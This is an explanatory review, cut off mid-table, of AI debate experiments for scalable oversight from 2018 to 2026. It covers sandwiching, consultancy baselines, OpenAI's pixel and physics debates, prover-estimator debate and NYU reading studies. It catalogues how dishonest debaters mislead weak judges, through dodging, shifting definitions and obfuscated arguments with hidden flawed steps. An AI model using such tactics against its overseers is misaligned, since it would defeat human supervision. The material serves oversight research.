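# AI debate experiments with human and model judges, 2018–2026

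## What a debate experiment measures

An AI debate experiment tests whether two opposing advocates can help a poorly informed judge reach the right answer. Two debaters, either people or language models, argue for different answers to the same question. A judge with less knowledge or ability than the debaters reads their arguments and picks an answer. The experimenters know which answer is right, so they can measure how often the judge picks it and compare that with the judge's accuracy in other setups, such as working alone or with a single adviser. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, and universities and AI companies have since run many versions of the experiment.

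Debate experiments respond to a weakness in how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward outputs that score well. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they cannot, training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably check alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adds that the supervision has to keep working once models pass roughly human-level performance. Debate is one proposed solution. A debater who makes a false claim faces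 an equally able opponent with every reason to expose it, so lying should be a losing strategy, provided that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Experiments are needed to test whether it is easier, because theory alone cannot settle the question.

### Testing oversight on questions with known answers

Supervision of systems that know more than anyone is hard to test because nobody could mark the results. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) suggested a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less able group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without expert help, and the experts judge the results only at the end. Cotra's example was health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned a great deal about symptoms and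 remedies, but it had been trained to imitate internet text, not to give the best advice it could. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get that advice out of it anyway.

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a small trial of sandwiching and made it cheaper by replacing the experts with an answer key. Participants chatted freely with an AI assistant while answering multiple-choice questions, some from specialist exams and some about long passages that they had only five minutes to read. With the assistant, they beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 percentage points and the assistant's scores by about 10. The trial used 100 questions per task and five people per group, and the researchers dropped one person from each group who had outscored the model unaided. Dropping them fits sandwiching, because someone who knows more than the model isn't a non-expert,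 but it also widens the measured gain.

Debate researchers score judges against an answer key, because without one they could not tell an informed judge from a deceived one. Any errors in the key therefore affect the score. One question that Michael and colleagues reproduce, about the specialties of two doctors in a science-fiction story, offered only two options, both wrong, and the debaters ended up arguing about what the question writer must have been thinking. Partly because of such cases, Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfectly informed judge would score only about 92.5% on their questions.

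Debate experiments often report two measures, accuracy and calibration. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final answer matches the answer key. Calibration is how closely the judge's confidence matches how often the judge is right. For example, a well-calibrated judge is right on 80% of the questions answered with 80% confidence.

### One question, from hidden passage to verdict

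Many debate experiments draw their questions from a single dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It contains 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions about English stories and articles that average roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The question writers read the whole passage first and earned bonuses for questions that hurried readers got wrong. To find those questions, the team gave five people 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and five more seconds to answer, while other readers had no time limit. About half the questions went into a HARD subset, which most of the hurried readers got wrong. On a sample of the full dataset, the majority vote of new readers with no time limit matched the answer key 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% on the HARD questions. Debate experiments need questions like these, whose answers are fairly clear to someone who has read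 the text but hard to find for someone who has not.

Michael and colleagues took HARD questions about science-fiction stories and kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had most often called the best distractor. They hid the story from the judge. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge helps little, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%.

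One question in the study was why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story "The Cool War", sells small arms to some Cubans. Answer A was that he wants a scapegoat for his own plans, and answer B was that he wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. Two human debaters, each with the full story, argued for different answers. Each speech could run to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could trust the wording.

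Debater A opened with a passage in which two arrested Cuban agents claim that a "fat little Russian" has framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov at the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for B and asked whether the little Russian was Pashkov. A replied with a line in which Pashkov describes himself as short and fat, and the judge moved to 60% for A but asked how the framing worked. In the third round A produced the best evidence, a sentence in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. A noted that this happens after the sale B kept citing. B quoted more of the sale, including Pashkov pocketing the invoice, which supported A's case. The judge finished at 99% for A, the correct answer.

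The researchers also put this question to a judge who had only one adviser, assigned to defend B. The adviser quoted the "disturbance" line repeatedly over eleven speeches. When the judge asked what evidence a defender of A would use, the adviser mentioned the arrest and the weapons but left out the planted invoice and the accusation of framing. The judge suspected that some evidence was missing but chose B with 60% confidence. Michael and colleagues selected these two transcripts for their contrast, so they illustrate how an opponent can help but not how often this happens.

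### The comparison conditions

A judge's accuracy in debate means little until there is something to set beside it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared most of the arrangements that researchers now use:

| Condition | What the judge has to go on |
|---|---|
| Direct question answering | The question and two answers |
| Direct question answering with the passage | The question, two answers and the full text |
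| Consultancy | One adviser, assigned to the right or the wrong answer |
| Open consultancy | One adviser, who chooses which answer to defend |
| Debate | Two debaters, assigned to opposite answers |
| Open debate | Two debaters, one of whom chooses an answer and leaves the other to the opponent |

Direct question answering without the passage gives the floor, the score a judge can reach from background knowledge and guesswork. It also detects contamination. The QuALITY stories are old and freely available online, so a language model judge may have been trained on them, and a high score without the passage would reveal this. Letting the judge read the full passage gives an approximate ceiling. The gap between this ceiling and the debate score measures how much accuracy is lost when the judge learns about the story from debaters instead of reading it.

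Consultancy, which the New York University group introduced in 2023, tests the effect of having an opponent by removing one debater. The judge still can't see the passage but can ask questions, and the remaining adviser can still quote the passage. The amount of argument also stays roughly the same. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) allowed a consultant 300 words per speech and each debater 150. If judges do better in debate than in consultancy, the most likely reason is that an opponent could respond.

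### Hidden text and unequal skill

In the QuALITY experiments, the debaters have a text that the judge lacks. This information asymmetry is easy to arrange, even when debaters and judge are equally capable. The alternative is a capability gap, in which everyone sees the same material but the debaters are better at the task. Kenton and colleagues created one by using a strong model as debater and weaker models as judges on mathematics, logic and science questions.

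What the judge can see affects how hard it is for debate to beat direct question answering. A judge who cannot see the story is close to guessing, so almost any relevant quotation helps. If the judge can see a mathematics problem and try to solve it alone, debaters can add only reasoning. The judge has to be able to follow that reasoning, and a confusing argument may leave the judge worse off than no argument at all.

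Evidence is also easier to check in hidden-text experiments. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the story, but there is no equally simple check for a step in an argument. Khan and colleagues regard the quotation check as essential, because without it a dishonest debater could invent an alternative plot and the judge could not tell. A long enough debate, however, would reveal the whole story and close the gap between debaters and judge. Michael and colleagues therefore capped quotations at about 1.8% of an average story per round and deducted a small amount from the judge's score for each extra round.

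Future AI systems will presumably have both advantages over their supervisors, so a result from one kind of experiment may not carry over to the other. Kenton and colleagues used graduate-level science questions both with and without an explanatory article for the debaters, which allows a fairly direct comparison.

### Why the baseline can decide the result

Consultancy scores depend on a number that the experimenters choose, namely how often the consultant defends the right answer. Call that share *p*. If the judge's accuracy is *h* with an honest consultant and *d* with a dishonest one, then

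accuracy = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Take some invented numbers. Suppose that a judge is right 95% of the time when the consultant is honest and 50% of the time when the consultant is dishonest. If a coin flip assigns the sides, consultancy scores 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%. Now suppose, again by invention, that the same judge scores 80% in debate. Debate wins by 7.5 points. But with the judge's two rates unchanged, consultancy draws level once consultants are honest on two-thirds of questions, and after that it pulls ahead:

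| Consultant defends the right answer | Consultancy score (invented) | Score from always accepting the consultant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 86% | 80% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 90% |
| 95% | 92.75% | 95% |

The debates are the same in the first row and the last, but debate beats consultancy in the first and loses to it by almost 13 points in the last. The invented 50% for dishonest consultants isn't wildly pessimistic, since dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time in the experiments of Michael and colleagues.

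Results from Kenton and colleagues help show which row is realistic. The answers their consultant model would have chosen for itself were right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text-only questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions involving images. With the invented rates, even the 71% figure gives consultancy a score of 82%, higher than the invented debate's. This calculation slightly overstates consultancy's score, because the questions a model gets wrong when it chooses its own answer are probably harder than average, and judges may catch fewer of those errors.

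Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, concluded that researchers should compare debate with a consultant who chooses which side to argue. Roger argued that if a model is rewarded during training for convincing the judge, and the truth is easier to argue for, then even a model with bad intentions does best by choosing the true answer. One reply disputed that the truth is easier to argue for. An expert could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one of them might accept either. Seeing the two proofs side by side makes the flaw visible.

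Another reply to Roger, from a researcher on the consultancy experiments, defended the coin flip. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising anything, as the third row of the table shows. Starting from 50% leaves more room to see what supervision adds. The same researcher agreed that open consultancy is a good baseline but said it should be compared with open debate, where a debater also chooses its side. That seems right. Coin-flip consultancy is a sensible way to test whether an opponent helps, though it poorly represents how people would actually use an AI adviser.

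Even a fair comparison of debate with consultancy can mislead if it gives only average accuracy. If an adviser chooses correctly on 900 of 1,000 questions, then at the same invented rates as before, the consultancy judge gets 905 right but accepts 50 of the adviser's 100 errors. A debate judge who is right 80% of the time, whether the adviser is right or wrong, gets 800 right and accepts 20 of the errors. Someone who wants answers today would prefer consultancy. For someone using the verdicts to train the adviser, rewarding those 50 errors may matter more than the accuracy lost by using debate. This is why Kenton and colleagues report the judge's score separately for questions on which the stronger model chose wrongly.

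## OpenAI, 2018–2020: the proposal, the pixel game and the physics debates

Debate began as a proposal for training AI systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a zero-sum game between two copies of a system, with a person as judge. Each copy receives the same question and states an answer. The copies then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge names a winner. They would learn by playing many rounds against each other (self-play), the method used to train the strongest Go and chess programs of the time. After training, a user needs only the opening answer, because training has favoured answers that survive a debate.

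"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Alice has no answer, and Bob wins. If both debaters are strong, they don't need to discuss the beaches or the February weather, because Alice would have raised a better objection if she had one. One short exchange can therefore be evidence about a large tree of possible arguments, much as a single game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

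The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hoped that if this claim held, honesty would be the best strategy for both debaters, self-play would find that strategy, and the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without debate.

In the original game, both agents choose their answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign one debater the wrong answer instead, as Irving and colleagues did. One reason is that people who choose freely may tell the truth out of habit, which is weak evidence of what a trained machine would do. Another is that if a debater assigned the honest answer can beat any liar, a system trained to win should end up honest.

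### What a weak judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with a simple, fast program H, which reads a question q and whatever the debaters have said, and outputs yes or no. "Fast" here means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The more turns they take, the harder the questions that H can settle:

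| What the judge reads | What it can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Whether H(q) = 1 | P |
| One agent's evidence x | Whether some x makes H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Evidence x and a reply y | Whether some x makes H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| A number of turns that can grow with the question | The same pattern, repeated | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited, and many problems whose answers nobody knows how to check quickly.

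Counting prime numbers shows how the game works. A program can quickly test whether one number is prime, but testing every number below an enormous limit would take far too long. In a debate, Alice states the total number of primes and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of her half-counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number is left.

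In a small invented example, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She correctly counts four between 1 and 8, but counts three between 9 and 16, where there are two. Bob picks the upper half. Alice then claims two primes for 9 to 12 and one for 13 to 16. Bob picks the lower group, because only 11 is prime there. Alice claims one prime in 9 and 10 and one in 11 and 12. Bob picks 9 and 10, and Alice says that 9 is prime. The judge only has to add up her counts and test whether 9 is prime. The debate takes four splits for 16 numbers and would take 20 for about a million.

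The result assumes that the judge never gets the final check wrong, that every claim along the way has one clear meaning, and that Bob knows at every split which half contains the error. A debater with unlimited computing power could find the error each time, but real debaters have limited computing power. Irving and colleagues stressed that they were offering an analogy and didn't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

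They also worried about conclusions that rest on many weak considerations, because a debate that focuses on one of them may reveal little about their combined weight. Another worry was that a debater much stronger than its opponent could tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Using copies of one model deals with that problem, but not with judges who reject true premises because of what they already believe, which researchers tested with people only later.

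### The pixel game

The measured experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, with no language. The judge was a small image classifier that could see only a few pixels of each image. Irving and colleagues trained it in advance on randomly chosen nonzero pixels, which are part of the pen stroke rather than the blank background. They then froze it, because training it during the debates would have required the correct labels, which debate is supposed to do without. On random pixels, the frozen judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

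The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each announced its digit, and then they took turns revealing nonzero pixels, one at a time, until the judge, a classifier, had six, or four in the harder version. The debater whose digit got the higher score from the judge won. The liar couldn't fake a pixel but could reveal the most misleading ones.

Both debaters chose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search rather than a trained model. The search simulated 10,000 possible continuations of the game before each move. It could query the judge during every simulation, so it approximated debaters who know exactly how the judge will react. For each image, the researchers tried all nine possible lies, and the liar won if any of them succeeded. They averaged three runs per lie to reduce noise in the search.

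| Pixels shown | Judge on random pixels | Debate, liar free to change digit | Debate, digits fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| Four | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Fixing the digits in advance raised the honest debater's win rate by more than 25 percentage points in games with four pixels. Without that rule, the liar won if the judge rated any wrong digit as the most likely of the ten. The honest debater could use a pixel to show that a 4 was not a 9, and the liar could then steer the judge towards a 7. Once the liar had to name a digit in advance, the honest debater had only one false claim to refute.

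The headline rise from 59.4% to 88.9% combines the effects of letting the debaters choose the pixels and having the judge compare two named digits instead of ten. Without commitment, the judge still considers all ten digits, so the rise from 59.4% to 74.4% better isolates the effect of the debaters' choices. That is a real gain, given that a liar chose half the pixels, but random pixels are an easy baseline to beat. The experiment had no equivalent of consultancy, so it can't show how much the opponent contributed.

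Small details of the rules also affected who won. In four-pixel games without commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when it moved second but only 51.0% when it moved first. Successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because the rules banned revealing blank pixels, since the easiest way to show that a digit is not an 8 is to reveal a gap where an 8 would have ink.

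### People in place of machines

Language models of the time could not hold a serious debate, so people debated instead. The 2018 paper introduced a website where two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge who couldn't see it. They could say anything and draw rectangles to show where they meant, but each could reveal only one pixel per game. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice can answer that grass would also be green just above and below the spot. Each further lie Bob tells has to fit more of the picture, until they disagree about a single pixel that Alice can reveal.

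The honest player usually won, but the games were informal, and there is no published count of games or wins. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, doubted that this result would carry over to machines. A judge could ask each player to name as many details of the photograph as possible in 15 seconds. A human liar would struggle to invent details that fast, but an AI system might not.

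Irving and Askell's paper called for social scientists to study debate with people as the two debaters and the judge. The experiments would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for each task and type of judge. They would need skilled debaters, because honesty might win only until someone learned to lie well. Irving and Askell also suggested that debate might make judges more accurate if they are good enough to follow corrections, while judges below some threshold would reward arguments that exploit their biases. They called this an intuition and didn't know on which side of the threshold most people fall. Inspired by research on unusually accurate forecasters, they proposed looking for "superjudges" and testing whether training improves people's judging.

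They also wrote that a useful test question needs a known answer, debaters who know more than the judge, a plausible wrong answer, and a few facts that the judge can check. The debate must be too short for a full proof, because a full proof would leave the opponent with nothing to add. The hidden-story experiments described earlier meet most of these conditions.

Irving and Askell had tried some debates between experts on theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. In one, the judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest expert didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. In an announcement that shares the paper's title, they said OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists.

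### Debating physics problems

In the second half of 2019 a team at OpenAI, whose main researchers were Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving, began running debates between people. After trying several subjects, they settled on problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need little mathematics but confuse most people. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

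At first the team planned a statistical comparison. Debaters would exchange free-text messages of up to 350 characters, and crowd workers would judge the transcripts. The researchers would then compare the judges' accuracy with people's accuracy before reading anything and after reading one explanation that might be right or wrong, a condition close to consultancy.

The team dropped the plan, partly because crowd workers rushed and partly because debate wasn't working. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question and could talk to the debaters didn't reliably find the right answer. The researchers decided that beating a baseline by a few points wouldn't tell them much, so they aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They planned to keep changing the rules, and looking for ways to beat them, until honest debaters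 had a clear advantage.

Liars kept finding new tactics. They dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or set up a misleading way of approaching the problem and filled it with true statements. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in 2020, listed the countermeasures, including these:

| What went wrong | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| The liar avoided the weak part of an argument | Debaters state separate claims and objections, and the next round covers only one disputed claim |
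| True claims added up to a misleading impression | Debaters may argue about which answer the claims really support |
| The liar shifted the meaning of a word | Cross-examination |
| The liar kept returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs part of a debater's score |
| Overstated confidence usually paid off | Debaters' probabilities earn scores for accuracy |

As an example of the last row, suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a liar gives it 99.99%. The claim will be true 98 times in 100, and each time the liar will look slightly better than an honest debater who said 98%. A suitable scoring rule penalizes the liar enough in the other two cases to outweigh those small gains.

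Cross-examination dealt with ambiguity. Suppose a liar says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and claims that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the lower range, the liar lists 2, 3 and 5; if the opponent challenges the upper range, the liar lists 5 and 7. Each claim is true if "between" includes both ends, but the liar has counted 5 twice, and a judge who follows only one branch may never notice.

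Under the new rule, the honest debater can ask what "between" means before choosing a branch. The question goes to a copy of the opponent saved when it made the claim, so the copy doesn't know how the debate continued. If the copy excludes 5 from the upper range, the claim of two primes there is false. If it includes 5 in both ranges, the addition is wrong because it counts 5 twice. If a dishonest debater later changes the definition, the honest debater can show the judge that it contradicts the copy's answer. In the complexity analogy, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

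People can't be copied, so the team needed substitutes for copying a debater. A debater surprised by an answer could return the debate to the point where the disputed word first appeared and replay it from there, or a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer the question. Backtracking required some good faith, because a losing player could otherwise use it to stall forever.

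The new rules appeared to help, but how much is unknown, because Barnes and Christiano reported which tactics defeated which rules and not how often judges were right. They improved the choice of judges by accepting only people who answered all five questions of a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Their debates are best read as a search for ways in which debate fails. Having a small team repeatedly try to cheat is a reasonable way to do that, and they found a problem they couldn't fix.

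### Arguments too large for either debater

Barnes and Christiano found that a liar can often build a long argument in which a few steps are false but neither debater can tell which. They called these obfuscated arguments. In one debate, Barnes played both sides, and the liar used Bernoulli's principle to argue about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

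Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors, and there is no known fast method for finding them. A liar who says that the number is prime can choose a value X and claim both that the number has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the liar splits the chosen range again. This is the prime-counting game without the assumption that Bob knows which half to pick.

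Barnes and Christiano also described how to do this for any false conclusion F. A debater chooses a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of those claims is false. Splitting each claim the same way gives four claims with exactly one error, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and someone who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

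Honest arguments can be long too, so judges can't simply distrust long ones. For one physics problem, Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of an honest argument and already had around 30 claims. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step for the honest side to win. A dishonest debater can also say that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater would say about an unsound one. The honest debater may have good reason to trust the sound argument, such as long experience with similar problems, but cannot pass that experience on to the judge.

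This greatly reduces what debate could achieve under the complexity analogy. Barnes and Christiano argued that if debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. These are roughly the conclusions with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and for a fast randomised program to check. A commenter suggested making debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could search the other's for unsupported steps. Barnes agreed that this works when the arguments are short enough, and expected practical debates to look something like it. But the attraction of debate had been that nobody would need to write out the whole argument.

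There is only fairly weak evidence that obfuscation is a common problem. When asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these physics arguments, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. A better physicist might have found them quickly. Still, the logical recipe shows that the weakness isn't limited to physics, and an AI system trained to win would have far more chances to learn the tactic than the few human debaters did.

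### Prover-estimator debate

Irving and other theorists looked for rules under which debaters couldn't win by obfuscation. A 2024 scheme called doubly-efficient debate guaranteed that an honest debater with limited computing power could win, but it required debaters to write out the complete argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the advantage of examining only a small part of the argument.

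Their protocol gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, states an answer and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw. He only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that subclaim down further, and the process repeats until human judgment can settle the last claim directly. At each stage Alice's reward is proportional to

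*s* × (*v* − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's earlier probability, and *s* is +1 if she called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. In the last round *v* is the human verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds it is the verdict that Bob's own new estimates imply, so he loses points if his estimates contradict each other. Bob receives the opposite of Alice's reward.

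In the earlier example, where Alice falsely calls a number prime, she could divide the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and claim, for each range, that the factor is not in it. Bob knows that one claim is false but not which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know which range contains the factor, and neither she nor Bob knows.

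Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can do something similar against any strategy of Alice's, using estimates that she can't tell from the truth on average. They also proved that an honest Alice can earn a guaranteed reward, but only under two further conditions. She must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument correctly, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some reasonably small ρ.

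Their example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies favour the drug, a quarter of those would have to be overturned before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. A proof with 100 essential steps is much more fragile, with ρ = 100, because an error in any step breaks the conclusion. The guaranteed reward shrinks by a factor of ρ with each additional level of the argument, so training on fragile arguments would produce almost no signal.

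When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true conclusions along with false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety. Replying to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem. Barnes argued that the original difficulty was telling a long honest argument from a long dishonest one, and that rejecting both doesn't solve it. Irving agreed. Brown-Cohen and Irving had left open whether most questions have stable arguments.

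The proof of the guarantee for Bob also gives no practical way to build him, because the procedure it uses to show that a suitable Bob exists requires the true answers. The computation he needs may also grow quickly with the number of subclaims per round. The upper bound in the proof contains a factor of 2 to the power 3*q* for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion when *q* is ten. An earlier version of the theory defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three additional authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

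In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe their study as the first complete attempt to train language models with this protocol. They used reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. Training had little effect. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed from that of the starting model. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

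Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn by gradient descent, not to scale alone. Their experiment can't establish this because the models were too weak to break a question into sensible parts, the debates were shallow, and the estimator was trained on correct labels instead of on the opposite of the prover's reward. Guan and Hou say the results don't refute the theory. They also didn't measure obfuscation, so whether the protocol would stop a capable model from hiding a flaw is still untested.

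## New York University, 2022: short debates that did not help readers

After OpenAI's physics debates, a group at New York University (NYU) tested much shorter debates in 2022 and measured judges' accuracy against baselines. People served as both writers and judges in two experiments, which used questions about stories from QuALITY. Judges had between 90 seconds and five minutes, too little time to read a full story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. Opposing arguments did not make the judges detectably more accurate in either experiment.

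### One argument for each answer

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues recruited 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork. The writers read whole stories and argued for the answers assigned to them. Each question paired the correct answer with a wrong one that had fooled hurried readers or that careful readers had called the best distractor. An argument could run to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong. The group also wanted the arguments as training data for language models, and released 2,944 of them, half for correct answers.

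The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had passed a short reading test. They had 90 seconds with the full story, then up to 30 more to choose an answer. Some saw only the story, some also saw the writers' quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. Clicking a quotation took the judge to its place in the story. Three judges answered each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question twice.

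One question asked what showed that Si, a space pilot, was humble. The correct answer was that he didn't expect to be a celebrity at a bar called the Kudos Room, and the wrong one was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The honest writer quoted Si's confusion when a woman at the bar noticed his space pin. The dishonest writer quoted a line about Si wanting something more tangible than a watch, and argued that Si cared little for prestige. Both writers had real evidence, but neither explained what was wrong with the other answer.

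Parrish and colleagues broke down accuracy by how they had picked the wrong option:

| Who had picked out the wrong option | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, so the experiment could detect an improvement. Adding the arguments then lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points. About half the questions are in the top row, so the average loss was between two and three points.

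Parrish and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures. If every judgment is treated as independent, with three judges for each of the 1,472 released pairs of arguments, the difference between two conditions has a rough margin of error of two points either way. The real margin is probably wider because each worker judged many questions. Even so, a benefit of five points or more from the arguments looks unlikely, though the evidence that they did harm is weaker.

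The result also depends on the baseline. Judges who saw the arguments and quotations together did 1 to 5 points better than judges who saw only the story. In most later experiments, quotations count as part of the debate, since choosing evidence is much of what a debater does. By that standard, the short debates probably helped a little, though the prose around the quotations did not.

Judges may have paid little attention to the arguments. Their median time was 54 seconds with quotations alone and 57 seconds with both quotations and arguments, although two full-length arguments come to about 170 words, which would take most people around 40 seconds to read. Judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story to read them. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments, while 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after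 finding them misleading. Judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them, but judges who reported reading the quotations did significantly better than those who did not.

Judges were also slightly more likely to choose the side with more material. Each additional quotation raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 4.2 points, and every ten extra words of argument raised it by 1.2. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so judges could not use length to tell which answer was right.

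### Adding a reply

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side responded to the other. Much of the value of debate might come from pointing out flaws in the opposing case. They tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They kept the original arguments and hired new freelance writers to rebut them, with further quotations if they wished. A writer supporting the correct answer earned 20 cents when a judge chose it, and a writer supporting a wrong answer earned 75 cents when a judge chose it or abstained.

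One pair of replies concerned an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The question was whether the ship mainly wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. The honest writer had already argued that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opposing reply said the masters were "likely bounty hunters from context clues" and quoted a comparison of the humans to snared rabbits. The honest side's reply quoted the ship saying that its masters only wished to question and examine the passengers. That quotation is strong evidence against bounty hunters, but a judge who saw it without the argument would have had the same evidence.

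The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, hiring 32 people through Upwork, running a pilot, and keeping the 16 who did best. These judges made one judgment before the replies and one after, with up to five minutes for each. They could see the story throughout. In one condition they also saw the arguments and quotations, and in the other they saw only the quotations, including any that came with the replies.

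Judges could also abstain. At first the payments made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and some said in a survey that they disliked looking indecisive. The researchers then raised the threshold to 75%. Under the new payments, a fully confident answer earned 45 cents if right and cost 55 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 20 cents.

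| Threshold and material | Correct, before → after replies | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, quotations only | 74.8% → 74.8% | 17.1% → 17.5% | 8.0% → 7.7% |
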